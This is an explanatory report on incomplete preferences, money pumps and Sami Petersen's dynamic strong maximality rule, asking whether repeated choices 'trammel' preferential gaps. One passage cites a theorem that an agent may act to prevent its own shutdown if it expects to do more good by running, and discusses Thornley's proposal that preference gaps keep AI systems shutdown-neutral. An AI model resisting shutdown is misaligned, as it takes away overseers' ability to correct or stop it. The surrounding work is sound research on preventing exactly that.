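# Dynamic strong maximality and the limits of trammelling when the decision tree is deterministic

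## Incomplete preferences and the worry that repeated choice completes them

Expected utility theory, the standard account of an agent's preferences, requires them to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of outcomes for which neither is true. Philosophers have long argued over whether this is a defect. The main objection is that such an agent can make a series of trades that leaves it with an outcome it ranks below the one it started with. The agent might avoid this by choosing more carefully, but the worry is then that careful choice over a long enough run may fill in the missing rankings, until the agent behaves as if its preferences had been complete from the start. This is called trammelling.

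Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a choice rule, dynamic strong maximality (DSM), that he takes to answer both charges. Roughly, the agent picks a plan that is acceptable now and that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. How well this answer works depends a good deal on what counts as a gap, a loss and a completed preference.

### Gaps and indifference

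X ≿ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines the other relations in terms of this one. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent (X ≈ Y) when both hold. When neither holds, it has a preferential gap (X ∥ Y), and X and Y are incomparable. Completeness requires at least one of X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X to hold for every pair, so it rules out preferential gaps.

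It is hard to tell a preferential gap from indifference by behaviour alone. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and an orange can take either without going against a preference, and so can an agent with a gap between them. Gustafsson points out that turning all of an expected utility maximiser's indifferences into gaps would make it no easier to exploit, so something other than exploitability has to distinguish the two.

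The usual way to tell indifference from a preferential gap is to improve one option slightly. Any improvement turns indifference into a preference, but a gap persists through at least some improvements to either option. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives an example of each. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first pot if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may well still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg.

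In the standard notation, A+ is a slightly improved A, A− is a slightly worsened A, and B is incomparable to all three. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, its preference for A+ over A would, by transitivity, require it to prefer A+ to B. It does not prefer A+ to B, so it is not indifferent between A and B. No utility function can represent its attitude either. Assigning equal utility to options between which the agent has no preference would require u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) = u(B), and therefore u(A+) = u(A), but the agent prefers A+ to A.

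The agent could still acquire a full ranking. Five full rankings preserve its preference for A+ over A: B could rank above A+, equal to A+, between A+ and A, equal to A, or below A. (Petersen lists these five for an example with the same structure, in the discussion below his post.) Completing the preferences means settling on one of the five.

We cannot tell from a single choice whether an agent's preferences have become complete. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. If someone takes a banana when an apple was also available, we learn that the banana was permissible, but not whether the apple was.

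### Trees, plans and money pumps

Here, a prospect is a final outcome that the agent can reach. Gustafsson also counts probability distributions over final outcomes as prospects, but the two definitions are equivalent when there are no chance events. A decision tree sets out the choices an agent may face, in order, with prospects at the ends of its branches. For example, an agent that holds A can keep it or swap it for B, and if it swaps, it can then keep B or swap it for A−. This tree has two choice points and three prospects.

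A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it may reach while following the plan. This tree allows three plans: keep A, swap once and keep B, or swap twice. The first plan needs no instruction for the later choice, because an agent that keeps A never reaches it.

A money pump is a sequence of choices that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. The standard example uses cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can get the academic to change three times and end up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

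This crude version fails if the academic has foresight, because an academic who sees the third exchange coming will refuse the second. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to leave the full professorship alone for good in return for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post. The middle offer is then in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and the academic would take associate. The opening offer is therefore in effect a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate post, and will pay as long as $20 is too little to reverse that preference. Yet they could have kept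 the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. Because the academic has a strict preference at every step, this is a forcing money pump.

In the tree with A, B and A−, by contrast, the agent may swap A for B, because it does not rank them, and may swap B for A− for the same reason. If it does both, it ends with A− when it could have kept A. But it may also stop at B or refuse the first swap. The pump is non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit the loss but do not require it.

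Petersen sets separate standards for forcing and non-forcing pumps. An agent is unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, so its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit either. An agent that settles for A when another plan led to A+ fails to be opportunistic, even though it has lost nothing it owned. Petersen calls an agent that meets both standards invulnerable, and since opportunism implies unexploitability, every opportunistic agent is invulnerable.

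Gustafsson denies that an agent with preferential gaps can be fully rational. He constructs a forcing money pump against such agents too, using a principle of precaution on which an agent should not give up A for a later choice between B and A− unless it prefers B to A. Thornley replied that the agent needs only a policy of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents Petersen's rule as a more formal version of this reply. Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an option that is no longer available may influence the next choice; Gustafsson treats such an option as a sunk cost.

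### Consistency without completeness

The argument that a gap is not indifference relied on transitivity, the principle that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Bradley thinks this demands too much of an agent with gaps, because transitivity can require a comparison that the agent has no grounds to make. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

| Student | Maths | English |
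|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better in a subject only when their ranges do not overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and on a par with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, and the teacher ranks them level. Ann's ranges overlap with Carol's in both subjects, so the teacher leaves that pair unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley does not think it irrational for her to decline. One might dispute the verdict on Bob and Carol, since two students who are each better at one subject seem at least as likely to be incomparable as equal, but Bradley needs only the structure of the example.

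Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It requires that if X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. The teacher's preferences satisfy this condition, but the academic's circular preferences violate it. An agent's preferences have at least one complete and transitive extension if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. For complete preferences, the condition is equivalent to transitivity.

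Suzumura consistency also meets the lower of Petersen's two standards, with little else required. He proves that a Suzumura consistent agent in a known tree without chance events cannot fall to a forcing pump, even if it treats each choice as though it were the last. Such a pump would need strict preferences to lead the agent to an option it likes less than the one it started with, and Suzumura consistency forbids that cycle. Avoiding opportunistic pumps takes more, because a preferential gap leaves several choices open and some of them lead to losses, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing.

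Optimality, the most familiar rule, requires the agent to choose an option that it likes at least as much as every other. If the agent has a gap between A and B and no other options, optimality permits neither. Maximality permits an option if the agent prefers no other available option to it, so it permits both A and B.

Under Bradley's own rule, strong maximality, the agent drops every option that is strictly worse than another, then every option that it is indifferent between and a dropped one, and repeats both steps until no more options can be dropped. This rule and maximality give different results in a case with the same structure as the teacher's. Suppose the agent prefers A to C, is indifferent between C and D, and has a gap between A and D. Maximality removes only C, which is worse than A. Strong maximality also removes D, because the agent is indifferent between C and D, leaving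 only A. Bradley's reason is that an agent that is indifferent between two options should not treat only one of them as choosable.

Repeated elimination can leave no options. If the agent prefers A to C and is indifferent both between C and D and between D and A, elimination removes C, then D, then A. These preferences are not Suzumura consistent, because they form a cycle that includes a strict preference. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, strong maximality always leaves at least one permissible choice if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

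When preferences are transitive, maximality and strong maximality coincide. Maximality drops only options that are worse than another, and strong maximality drops those too. Conversely, if strong maximality drops X, then a chain of indifferences links X to some Y, and the agent prefers some Z to Y. Transitivity gives X ≈ Y and then Z ≻ X, so maximality also drops X.

The preferences over A, A+, A− and B are transitive, so in a single choice among them the agent need only avoid options that are worse than another available option. For example, if the options are A, A+ and B, it may choose A+ or B.

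### The trammelling worry

The suspicion that gaps in preferences do not last became prominent in an exchange between Elliott Thornley and the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. Wentworth had once argued that nothing need be wrong with a system that refuses to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. Neither pursued the matter until Thornley proposed, in an entry to the AI Alignment Awards contest, using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) then set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

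Wentworth and Lorell picture two people who share one pizza and accept a swap only if both want it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and rank anchovy against neither, so pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A+, A and B. When they hold mushroom, John vetoes a move to anchovy, and when they hold anchovy, David vetoes a move to pepperoni. Both could gain from a contract under which each sometimes waives his veto. With suitable probabilities, they would end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. But once both vetoes are gone, the pair rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their preferences no longer have gaps. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit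 itself in advance to a more complete ranking. They present the argument as a core idea, not a rigorous proof, and acknowledge the awkwardness of having the two people trade without looking ahead yet sign the contract for the sake of the future. Thornley objects that a different rule for choosing between incomparable options removes the incentive.

Petersen considers the worry that an agent following his rule, DSM, avoids losses only because the rule, in certain sequences of choices or after enough of them, makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. He checks whether the set of permissible options shrinks, whereas Wentworth, replying to him, cared about whether the agent comes to behave as if it ranked every option.

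*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem of Thornley's, which shows that under certain conditions an agent will choose to prevent its own shutdown if it expects to do more good while it keeps running. Thornley's remedy relies on gaps in the agent's preferences between outcomes that differ in when shutdown comes. These gaps leave the agent with no reason to press or protect the button, so the remedy fails if they close.

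### What the agent knows about the tree

On Petersen's account, whether trammelling can occur depends on how much the agent knows about the decision tree. Suppose an agent trades A for B and may later be offered A+ in exchange for B. Under certainty, the agent knows from the outset that the offer will come. Under uncertainty, the offer depends on a chance event to which the agent assigns a probability, say one half. The tree then includes a chance node, where the outcome of that event determines what happens next. Uncertainty about the tree's shape can be treated the same way as long as the agent assigns probabilities to the possible shapes, because they can be combined into a single tree that begins with a chance event.

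The unaware agent believed that B was final and had never conceived of the further offer, which is different from thinking it unlikely. An agent that knows its tree, or has probabilities over it, can adopt a plan at the start that covers every branch. The unaware agent's plan does not cover the new choice, so the agent has to decide again after it has already given up A. Petersen calls the discovery of the new choice "awareness growth". It can reveal new prospects, or only a new chance to reach old ones.

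For trees the agent can foresee, with or without chance events, his case against trammelling is a conceptual argument about permissible plans. For trees with unforeseen branches, he gives formal results, but only when there are no chance events. The six decision problems that follow also have no chance events. In some, the agent knows the whole tree, and in others it discovers a branch only after it has begun to choose.

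## A sequence of trades that can end in a loss

The first of the six problems is the tree from the previous section in which the agent may swap A for B and then B for A−. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this tree the single-souring money pump because the loss comes from one soured copy of A. The tree is about as small as a dynamic choice problem can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines such a problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

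A myopic agent treats each choice as though no other will follow, and it has no preference between the options at either step. If it decides each time by tossing a fair coin, it ends with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time.

An agent with transitive preferences that was indifferent between A and B would avoid the loss. Because it prefers A to A−, it would also prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap. The agent with a gap does not prefer B to A−, so its preferences do not rule out that swap, which is why critics of incomplete preferences use this tree.

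But the agent is not forced to accept either offer. Petersen's Proposition 1 had already shown that forcing pumps cannot work on a Suzumura consistent agent that applies strong maximality, even a myopic one.

The proof covers only strict preferences. If a pump includes a choice with two or more permissible options, the agent may take the harmless one, so the pump is non-forcing by definition. But the result does not help an agent that chooses among permissible options at random and ends up with A−, which is the kind of agent the choice rule is meant for.

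### Why planning ahead is not enough

Looking at the whole tree before moving may not solve the problem. Decision theorists have several accounts of how an agent uses such foresight, and the simplest is naive choice. At each choice point, a naive agent looks ahead, picks the plan it likes best among those still available, and starts on it, without regard to what it had planned earlier.

Suppose a naive agent uses ordinary strong maximality. At the start it compares three plans, which lead to A, B and A−. It rejects the plan that leads to A− because A is better, and it may adopt either of the others. Say it plans to swap A for B and keep B. After the swap, it evaluates its plans afresh, with only B and A− still available. It no longer has A as a reason to reject A−, and it does not prefer B to A−. It may therefore take A−, even though it had planned to keep B.

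The loss is possible because strong maximality can violate Set Expansion when preferences are incomplete. Set Expansion requires that if two options are both permissible in some set, any larger set permits both or neither. Choice rules satisfy it when preferences are complete and transitive, because two permissible options must then be equally good, so any new option that beats one also beats the other. With preferential gaps, an agent choosing between B and A− may choose either. If we add A, it may still choose B but not A−. A naive agent moving through the tree faces the larger set first, so it can rule out A− and later find it permissible again.

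### Dynamic strong maximality and its two wordings

Petersen's remedy is to let the earlier, larger set settle the matter. Under dynamic strong maximality, a plan is permissible at a choice point if and only if it meets two conditions:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point;
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

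Condition (b) is a tie-breaker. When several plans satisfy condition (a), the agent checks whether some of them had a better standing earlier and, if so, drops the rest. Petersen stresses that the rule therefore never requires an agent to act against its preferences, because the agent chooses only among plans that are already strongly maximal.

The summary at the start of his post words condition (b) differently. There, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not "previously strictly dominated" by another such plan. Taken literally, this wording changes the result in the single-souring tree, because it permits A−. At the later choice, the currently acceptable plans are to keep B and to take A−. The agent has never preferred B to A−. The only prospect that ever dominated A− is A, and keeping A is no longer available, so it cannot count as "another such plan".

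The definition in terms of choiceworthiness avoids this if we count one plan as more choiceworthy than another when only the first was in an earlier choice set, meaning the set of plans permissible at that point. At the start, the choice set contained the plans to keep A and to swap once and keep B, but not the plan that leads to A−. So when the agent later chooses between keeping B and taking A−, the plan to keep B counts as more choiceworthy, and condition (b) excludes A−.

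| Choice point | Available results | Strongly maximal | Permissible on the dominance wording | Permissible on the choice-set reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice | A, B, A− | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Later choice | B, A− | B, A− | B, A− | B |

A looser version of the dominance wording would also exclude A−. It would count any plan that was available earlier, including plans the agent can no longer follow. This comes close to Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. One drawback is that it can leave the agent with no permissible option. Suppose the agent means to keep A but ends up by mistake on a branch that contains only A−. Since A− is worse than A, which the agent gave up, the looser wording rules it out. On the choice-set reading, A− is permissible there, since no acceptable rival has a better record.

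The looser wording also fails for some agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. In the earlier example, the agent prefers A to C, is indifferent between C and D, and has a gap between A and D. Suppose we add a prospect E that is incomparable to all three, and the agent can take A, take C, or move on to a choice between D and E. At the start, strong maximality removes C and D, as before, and leaves A and E. If the agent moves on, no wording in terms of strict dominance excludes D, because the agent never strictly preferred anything to D. The choice-set reading does exclude it, because E was in the earlier choice set and D was not. Petersen means his results to hold without transitivity, so this is the reading that fits them, and the rest of the report uses it.

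Condition (b) always leaves an agent with at least one permissible plan. Strong maximality rules out a plan only by comparison with other available plans, and no new plans become available later. A plan that is in the choice set therefore remains strongly maximal for as long as the agent can still follow it. Of the plans that are acceptable now, those that entered the choice set earliest were in it whenever any of the others were, so they are permissible.

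### What a planning agent can reach

Unlike a naive agent using plain strong maximality, one using DSM is dynamically consistent under certainty (Proposition 2). Any plan it finds acceptable now will remain acceptable to it as it carries the plan out, and any continuation it finds acceptable later will be part of a plan it would have found acceptable at the start.

Most of the proof follows from the observation about shrinking sets, which decision theorists call Set Contraction. An option that is permissible in a large set is still permissible in any smaller set that contains it. So if a plan is strongly maximal at the start and the agent follows it, the plan remains strongly maximal at every later point. It has also been in every choice set since the start, so no rival can have a better record, and condition (b) does not rule it out.

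For the reverse direction, suppose the agent has followed an acceptable plan to some later point, and that another plan was not acceptable at the start. The plan it followed is still available and, as we have just seen, still acceptable. Because that plan was in the first choice set and the other was not, condition (b) excludes the other plan. Whatever the agent finds acceptable at the later point must therefore have been acceptable at the start. This half of the argument requires the agent to have reached that point by an acceptable plan. An agent that reached a branch with only A− by mistake will find A− acceptable, though it would not have chosen it at the start.

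An agent that chooses naively using DSM can therefore reach all and only the strongly maximal end points of a tree (Petersen's Corollary 1). In the single-souring tree those end points are A and B. The agent can never end with A−, so it is opportunistic, but it may still give up A for B. Whether this is enough to say that its gap between A and B stays open is a separate question, which arises when the same two options return several times. The agent can also change its mind without any loss. For example, if a third prospect, incomparable to both A and B, were available after the first swap, the agent could set out for B and then settle on the third prospect.

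For transitive preferences, Corollary 1 also implies that every end point DSM rules out is worse than some other end point in the tree. A rule that permitted more end points than DSM would therefore permit a loss or a missed gain, and so would not keep the agent opportunistic.

Petersen's post refers readers to a "final version" for the exact statements and proofs of the results in this section, and warns that he has not updated most of the post to match it. That version appears to be *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which his CV lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the paper starts from a conflict between two widely held ideas: Robert Aumann's claim that completeness is neither an accurate description of people nor a compelling norm for them, and the view that rational choices over time should be consistent. It characterises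 the most permissive preference-based choice rule of its kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. The post assumes only Suzumura consistency, so its results for intransitive preferences may not appear in the paper.

### Agents that predict their own choices

A naive agent evaluates plans without asking whether it will stick to them. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction to predict what it will do. It starts from the last choices in the tree, works out what it would do there, and treats each of those choices as the prospect it would lead to. It repeats this until it reaches the start. The academic in the earlier example used this method to see through the dean's offers.

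Backward induction requires a definite prediction at each later choice, and a preferential gap does not provide one. In the single-souring tree, a sophisticated agent using plain strong maximality cannot predict whether it would keep B or take A−. Petersen uses a procedure that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995 for such ties. The agent solves the problem once for each way the tie might go, then compares the solutions. If it would keep B, the opening choice is between A and B, and either is acceptable. If it would take A−, the opening choice is between A and A−, and it keeps A. After comparing these solutions, it settles on A or B. Rabinowicz proposes that the agent then follows its plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate. At the later choice it has none, because it does not prefer A− to B.

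Splitting handles this tree, but the result becomes sensitive to detail when there are ties on more than one branch. Consider a root from which the agent can go left, to a choice between A− and B, or right, to a choice between A and B. Both later choices are ties. The agent could resolve them in four ways:

| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | What the agent may then pick at the root |
|---|---|---|
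| A− | A | A |
| A− | B | A− or B |
| B | A | A or B |
| B | B | B |

An agent that resolves each tie arbitrarily and ignores its past choices may end up with the outcome in the second row. It assumes it would take A− on the left and B on the right, has no preference between them, and goes left to A−, although it could have had A by going right. It makes this mistake because it compares only the options that remain after it settles the local ties, and A is no longer one of them.

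If the agent instead works out all four rows and compares all the solutions together, it rejects A− because A is among them. But it might also split the problem into cases, one tie at a time. Suppose it first assumes that it would take A on the right, finds A and B acceptable, and picks B. Then it assumes that it would take B on the right, finds A− and B acceptable, and picks A−. Finally, it compares B with A− and may choose A−. So whether the agent avoids the loss depends on whether it carries forward all the acceptable solutions or just one from each case.

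Carrying everything forward does not solve the problem in general, though. One example is the agent that prefers A to C, is indifferent between C and D, and has a gap between A and D. At the root it can take D or move on to a choice between A and C. It would take A at the later choice, where there is no tie, so at the root it compares A with D, has no preference, and may take D. But D is not strongly maximal in the full set of A, C and D. The agent misses this because backward induction has already removed C from the comparison. Someone who doubts Bradley's argument for strong maximality may not regard ending with D as a loss, since the agent does not prefer A to D, but it is a failure by Petersen's standard.

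Petersen's Proposition 4 gives the general result that sophisticated choice with splitting, based on strong maximality, does not guarantee that a Suzumura consistent agent is opportunistic. He traces this to two features present in these examples: strong maximality violates Set Expansion, and backward induction makes local comparisons.

By Proposition 5, the same procedure with DSM always reaches a strongly maximal end point when there is no uncertainty. In the tree with two ties, the choice set at the root contains the plans that lead to A and B. On the left, B is in that earlier choice set and A− is not, so the agent knows that it would take B. This rules out the first two rows of the table, and the agent ends with A or B however it splits the remaining tie. In the tree with C and D, condition (b) has no effect because there is no point earlier than the root. Condition (a) excludes D, as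 long as the agent applies it to every plan available at the root, including the plan that leads to C, which it would never carry out.

With this repair, the agent must work out which plans were acceptable at the first choice before it can predict what it would do at the last. In a tree without chance events, working this out already gives the agent its answer, so backward induction adds little. Backward induction matters more when the tree contains chance events. Petersen extends the naive result to a broad class of such trees in Proposition 3, and the sophisticated result to a still broader class in Proposition 6.

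The third principle, resolute choice, comes from Edward McClennen (1990). A resolute agent picks its favourite plan at the start and carries it out, even if this goes against its later preferences. (In discussions of AI alignment, an informal version is called "updatelessness".) Resolute choice avoids the loss almost by construction, because the agent never acts on a plan that looked inferior at the outset, so Petersen omits a formal proof. In the single-souring tree, a resolute agent that plans to keep B will keep B, and so will a naive agent using DSM. If they came to prefer another available option on the way, the resolute agent would ignore the new preference, while the agent using DSM would follow it.

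### What the results assume

That difference brings out the first assumption, that preferences stay the same throughout the tree. Suppose the agent starts with a gap between A− and B, gives up A for B, and then comes to prefer A− to B. At the later choice, only A− is strongly maximal. Condition (b) compares A− only with other plans that are acceptable now, and there are none, so the agent takes A− even though it still prefers A to it. Changing preferences can hurt agents with complete preferences in much the same way, so the problem is not specific to gaps.

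Petersen also assumes that trees are finite, so they contain finitely many plans. In an infinite tree, an agent could go on improving A forever, first to A+, then to something slightly better, and so on. Every plan on which it eventually stopped would be worse than one on which it stopped later, so no such plan would be maximal. Complete preferences would not help here either.

Foresight matters more to the contrast with critics. Proposition 1 holds for a myopic agent, but Proposition 2 does not, because it requires the first choice set to cover the whole tree. An agent that discovers the offer of A− only after accepting B never had a plan that led to A−, and Petersen needs an extended rule, Global-DSM, to handle such discoveries. DSM also assumes some memory. At the later choice, the agent has to know that it once rejected the plan that leads to A−, or it would find the two options on a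 par. It doesn't need to remember the entire tree, only which end points were acceptable at the start.

The last assumption concerns prediction. In Newcomb problems, a predictor arranges the agent's options in advance according to what it expects the agent to do. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that considers choosing differently at the end must also suppose that its earlier options would have been different, so it cannot hold the tree fixed while it compares plans. Petersen notes that when the predictor is perfect, his notion of certainty rules out one such case, a sequential version with transparent boxes by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus. His results for sophisticated choice do not need to exclude it.

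### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

This supports the claim that an agent can have preferential gaps and still avoid every loss in a tree that it knows. Gustafsson's case for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* is about what is rational, so he can accept that such an agent is possible and still deny that a rational agent would choose this way.

His argument starts from the later choice in the single-souring tree, where the agent faces B and A−. If it does not rank them, it may rationally take either, so giving up A risks ending up with A−. The agent has no reason to take this risk, because it does not prefer B to A, and so the principle of precaution described earlier requires it to keep A. Keeping A does no harm in this tree, but once the principle can require the agent to make certain choices, someone can design a tree in which those choices lead to a loss.

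Suppose the agent prefers B+ to B, B to B−, and A to A−, and has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It can take B or move on. If it moves on, it can take A, take B−, or move on again to a final choice between B+ and A−, where it may take either. At the middle choice, precaution forbids moving on, because the agent would give up A for a choice between B+ and A−, and it does not prefer B+ to A. It may therefore take either A or B−. At the opening choice, precaution also forbids moving on, because the agent would give up B for a choice between A and B−. So it has to take B, although it could have had B+ by moving on twice. If B is just B+ minus a fee, the agent's preferences and the principle have forced it to pay to protect itself from its own later choices.

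Each step of this reasoning relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the premise that which options are rational at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree that the agent can still reach from there. DSM rejects this premise. At the start of the tree just described, the strongly maximal results are A and B+. An agent using DSM that reaches the final choice will therefore take B+, because B+ was in the earlier choice set and A− was not. So there is no risk of A− at the middle choice or of B− at the opening choice, and the agent can accept the principle of precaution without ever having to act on it. The agent may aim for A or B+, but may not settle for B.

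Gustafsson regards this as letting a sunk cost determine the choice. He could argue for this with a case of two agents who have identical preferences, each of whom now holds B and can swap it for A−. The first gave up A to get B, and the second received B as a gift. They have the same options and the same future, yet DSM permits only the second to make the swap. If the swap is rational for the second agent, it is hard to see why a past that neither can change should make it irrational for the first.

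Honouring a sunk cost is usually wrong because the agent passes up something better for the sake of what it has already spent. An agent that refuses A− because it once held A, however, passes up nothing better, since it does not prefer A− to B. The past only decides between options when the agent prefers neither. Condition (b) also has no effect on an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive. Any two plans that are acceptable to such an agent at the same point are equally good, so if one was in an earlier choice set, so was the other. DSM and separability diverge only when the agent's preferences have gaps, and it would beg the question against incomplete preferences to insist on separability merely because it holds for complete ones.

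Gustafsson can answer that separability is plausible in its own right, as a principle about what matters to a choice, and that the example of the two agents with B illustrates this without mentioning completeness. The disagreement does come down to separability. Someone who finds it compelling will regard DSM as a way for an agent to avoid losses by choosing irrationally. But even if DSM is irrational, the argument that gaps must harm an agent, and so put a capable agent under pressure to get rid of them, works only if the agent can't use such a rule or does worse by its own preferences when it does. In the single-souring tree, an agent that uses DSM with foresight and memory ends with A or B, and neither is worse than anything else it could have had.

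## The same two options offered again and again

An agent that uses DSM in the single-souring tree may end with A or B. A tree with no bad option helps show whether picking one of them removes the preferential gap between them. In this tree, the agent chooses between A and B three times in a row. Only what it holds after the third choice counts, and it knows all of this from the start. Petersen begins his discussion of trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with a similar case, in which an agent that cannot compare A and B picks A. He asks whether it must now refuse B in later choices between the two.

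### Eight plans and two results

Without chance events, a plan takes the agent along a single path, so a plan here is one of eight sequences of three choices. The right-hand column gives the results for a variant where the agent pays a small fee each time it changes what it holds.

| Choices in order | Result | Result with a fee for each change |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A | A |
| A, A, B | B | B less one fee |
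| A, B, A | A | A less two fees |
| A, B, B | B | B less one fee |
| B, A, A | A | A less one fee |
| B, A, B | B | B less two fees |
| B, B, A | A | A less one fee |
| B, B, B | B | B |

Without the fee, four plans lead to A and four lead to B. Neither result is worse than the other, so all eight plans are permissible under strong maximality.

Suppose the agent takes A first. Four plans remain, two leading to A and two to B. All four were in the choice set at the start, so condition (b) of DSM, which favours plans with a better earlier record, cannot separate them. If the agent takes A again, one plan leading to A and one leading to B remain, and both are still permissible. At the third choice it may take either option, just as it could if that were its only choice. The same holds for longer sequences. With n choices there are 2ⁿ plans, half of them ending in A, so an agent facing 100 choices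 may take A 99 times in a row and still finish with B.

Petersen says that DSM constrains which end points an agent reaches but not how it gets there. He finds it unclear what it would mean, formally, for the first choice to bind the later ones. One natural meaning is that a result that was permissible at the start is still within reach but no longer permissible. Under DSM, this never happens to an agent that has followed a permissible plan, because a plan that was permissible at the start stays permissible for as long as the agent can follow it.

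This tree is a rather weak test for trammelling, though. An agent indifferent between A and B would have the same eight permissible plans and the same freedom at every later point. The example therefore shows that repeated choice does not turn the gap into a strict preference, but it does not rule out that the gap has turned into indifference, which would also complete the agent's preferences. Telling a gap from indifference requires a tree with an improved or worsened option.

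### The mule and the soured option

Petersen wrote this part of his argument with Eric Chen. Their second example has the same structure as the single-souring tree. Once the agent has swapped A for B, DSM requires it to refuse A−, even though it has no preference between B and A−. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this refusal.

The agent may then seem to have completed its preferences in effect. Of the five full rankings compatible with its preference for A over A−, only the two that put B above A or level with A would lead an agent to swap A for B and then stop. (Petersen and Chen speak of a single surviving completion, which is right if we ignore ties.) From here on, the agent acts exactly as an agent with either ranking would.

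Petersen and Chen reply that no plan leading to A− was permissible even before the first move, because A is better than A−. After the swap, the agent refuses only what it would have refused beforehand, so it is no more trammelled at the second choice than at the first. They rely here on Richard Bradley's distinction between permissible, mandatory and actual choices. At the start, A and B were both permissible and neither was mandatory, and choosing B does not make it mandatory in retrospect.

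Bradley also concludes that preferences can explain why someone did not make certain choices, but often cannot explain why she made the particular choice she did. For that we have to look elsewhere, for example to how she framed the options, which option was more salient, or social norms. The agent's preferences and DSM together explain why it did not end with A−, but not why it ended with B when it could have kept A.

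Petersen and Chen also give the example of a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Each is five metres from the mule, in different directions. The mule picks one arbitrarily and sets off. Once we see which way it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but Petersen and Chen see no problem in that, because the mule picked its plan arbitrarily, as they wanted.

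However, the prediction depends on whether walking tires the mule, which they leave out. If it doesn't, the mule is in the same position as the agent with three free choices. DSM allows it to change its mind halfway, so the direction in which it is walking does not settle where it will end up. If walking does tire the mule, setting off for the water and then turning back would get it the hay after a longer walk, which is worse than getting the hay directly. The hay after a detour is then A−, the hay reached directly is A, and the water is B. The mule's problem becomes the single-souring tree, and DSM does require it to carry on to the water.

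The same thing happens in the three-choice tree with the fee. Suppose the agent prefers A without a fee to A with one, and likewise for B, but cannot compare any version of A with any version of B. Then only two of the eight plans, A three times and B three times, are strongly maximal. If the agent takes A first, it can no longer get B without a fee. It has no preference between A and B less one fee, but DSM requires it to stay with A, because A three times was in the earlier choice set and the plans that switch to B were not. This holds for any fee the agent would rather not pay, however small.

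On Petersen and Chen's account, the agent still isn't trammelled, because B less a fee was never permissible. But it turns down every later chance to swap A for something it does not rank below A, and it does so because of an earlier choice between two options it also did not rank. I can see why someone would say the preferential gap has closed.

This also means that an option can be mandatory for an agent that does not prefer it, so we cannot infer what the agent may do from its preferences between the available options. Seamus Bradley reaches a related conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about a person who cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. He argues that someone with incomplete preferences can be rational over a sequence of choices, and that the relationship between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume.

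### What the theorem proves

By Corollary 1, a naive agent using DSM can reach all and only the strongly maximal end points of a known tree. Permissible plans also stay permissible. Both are mathematical results, and Wentworth disputes neither.

To conclude that there is no trammelling, Petersen also has to claim that trammelling depends on what was permissible beforehand, not on what the agent goes on to do. No theorem about decision trees can establish this claim, and Petersen asks readers to evaluate this part of his case as a conceptual argument.

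As a fallback for sceptics, he suggests adapting his formal results for trees with unforeseen branches to trees that the agent knows. When a reader asked whether he had a proof for known trees, he pointed to this suggestion. But those results also measure trammelling by how many options remain permissible, so they would reassure only sceptics who accept that measure.

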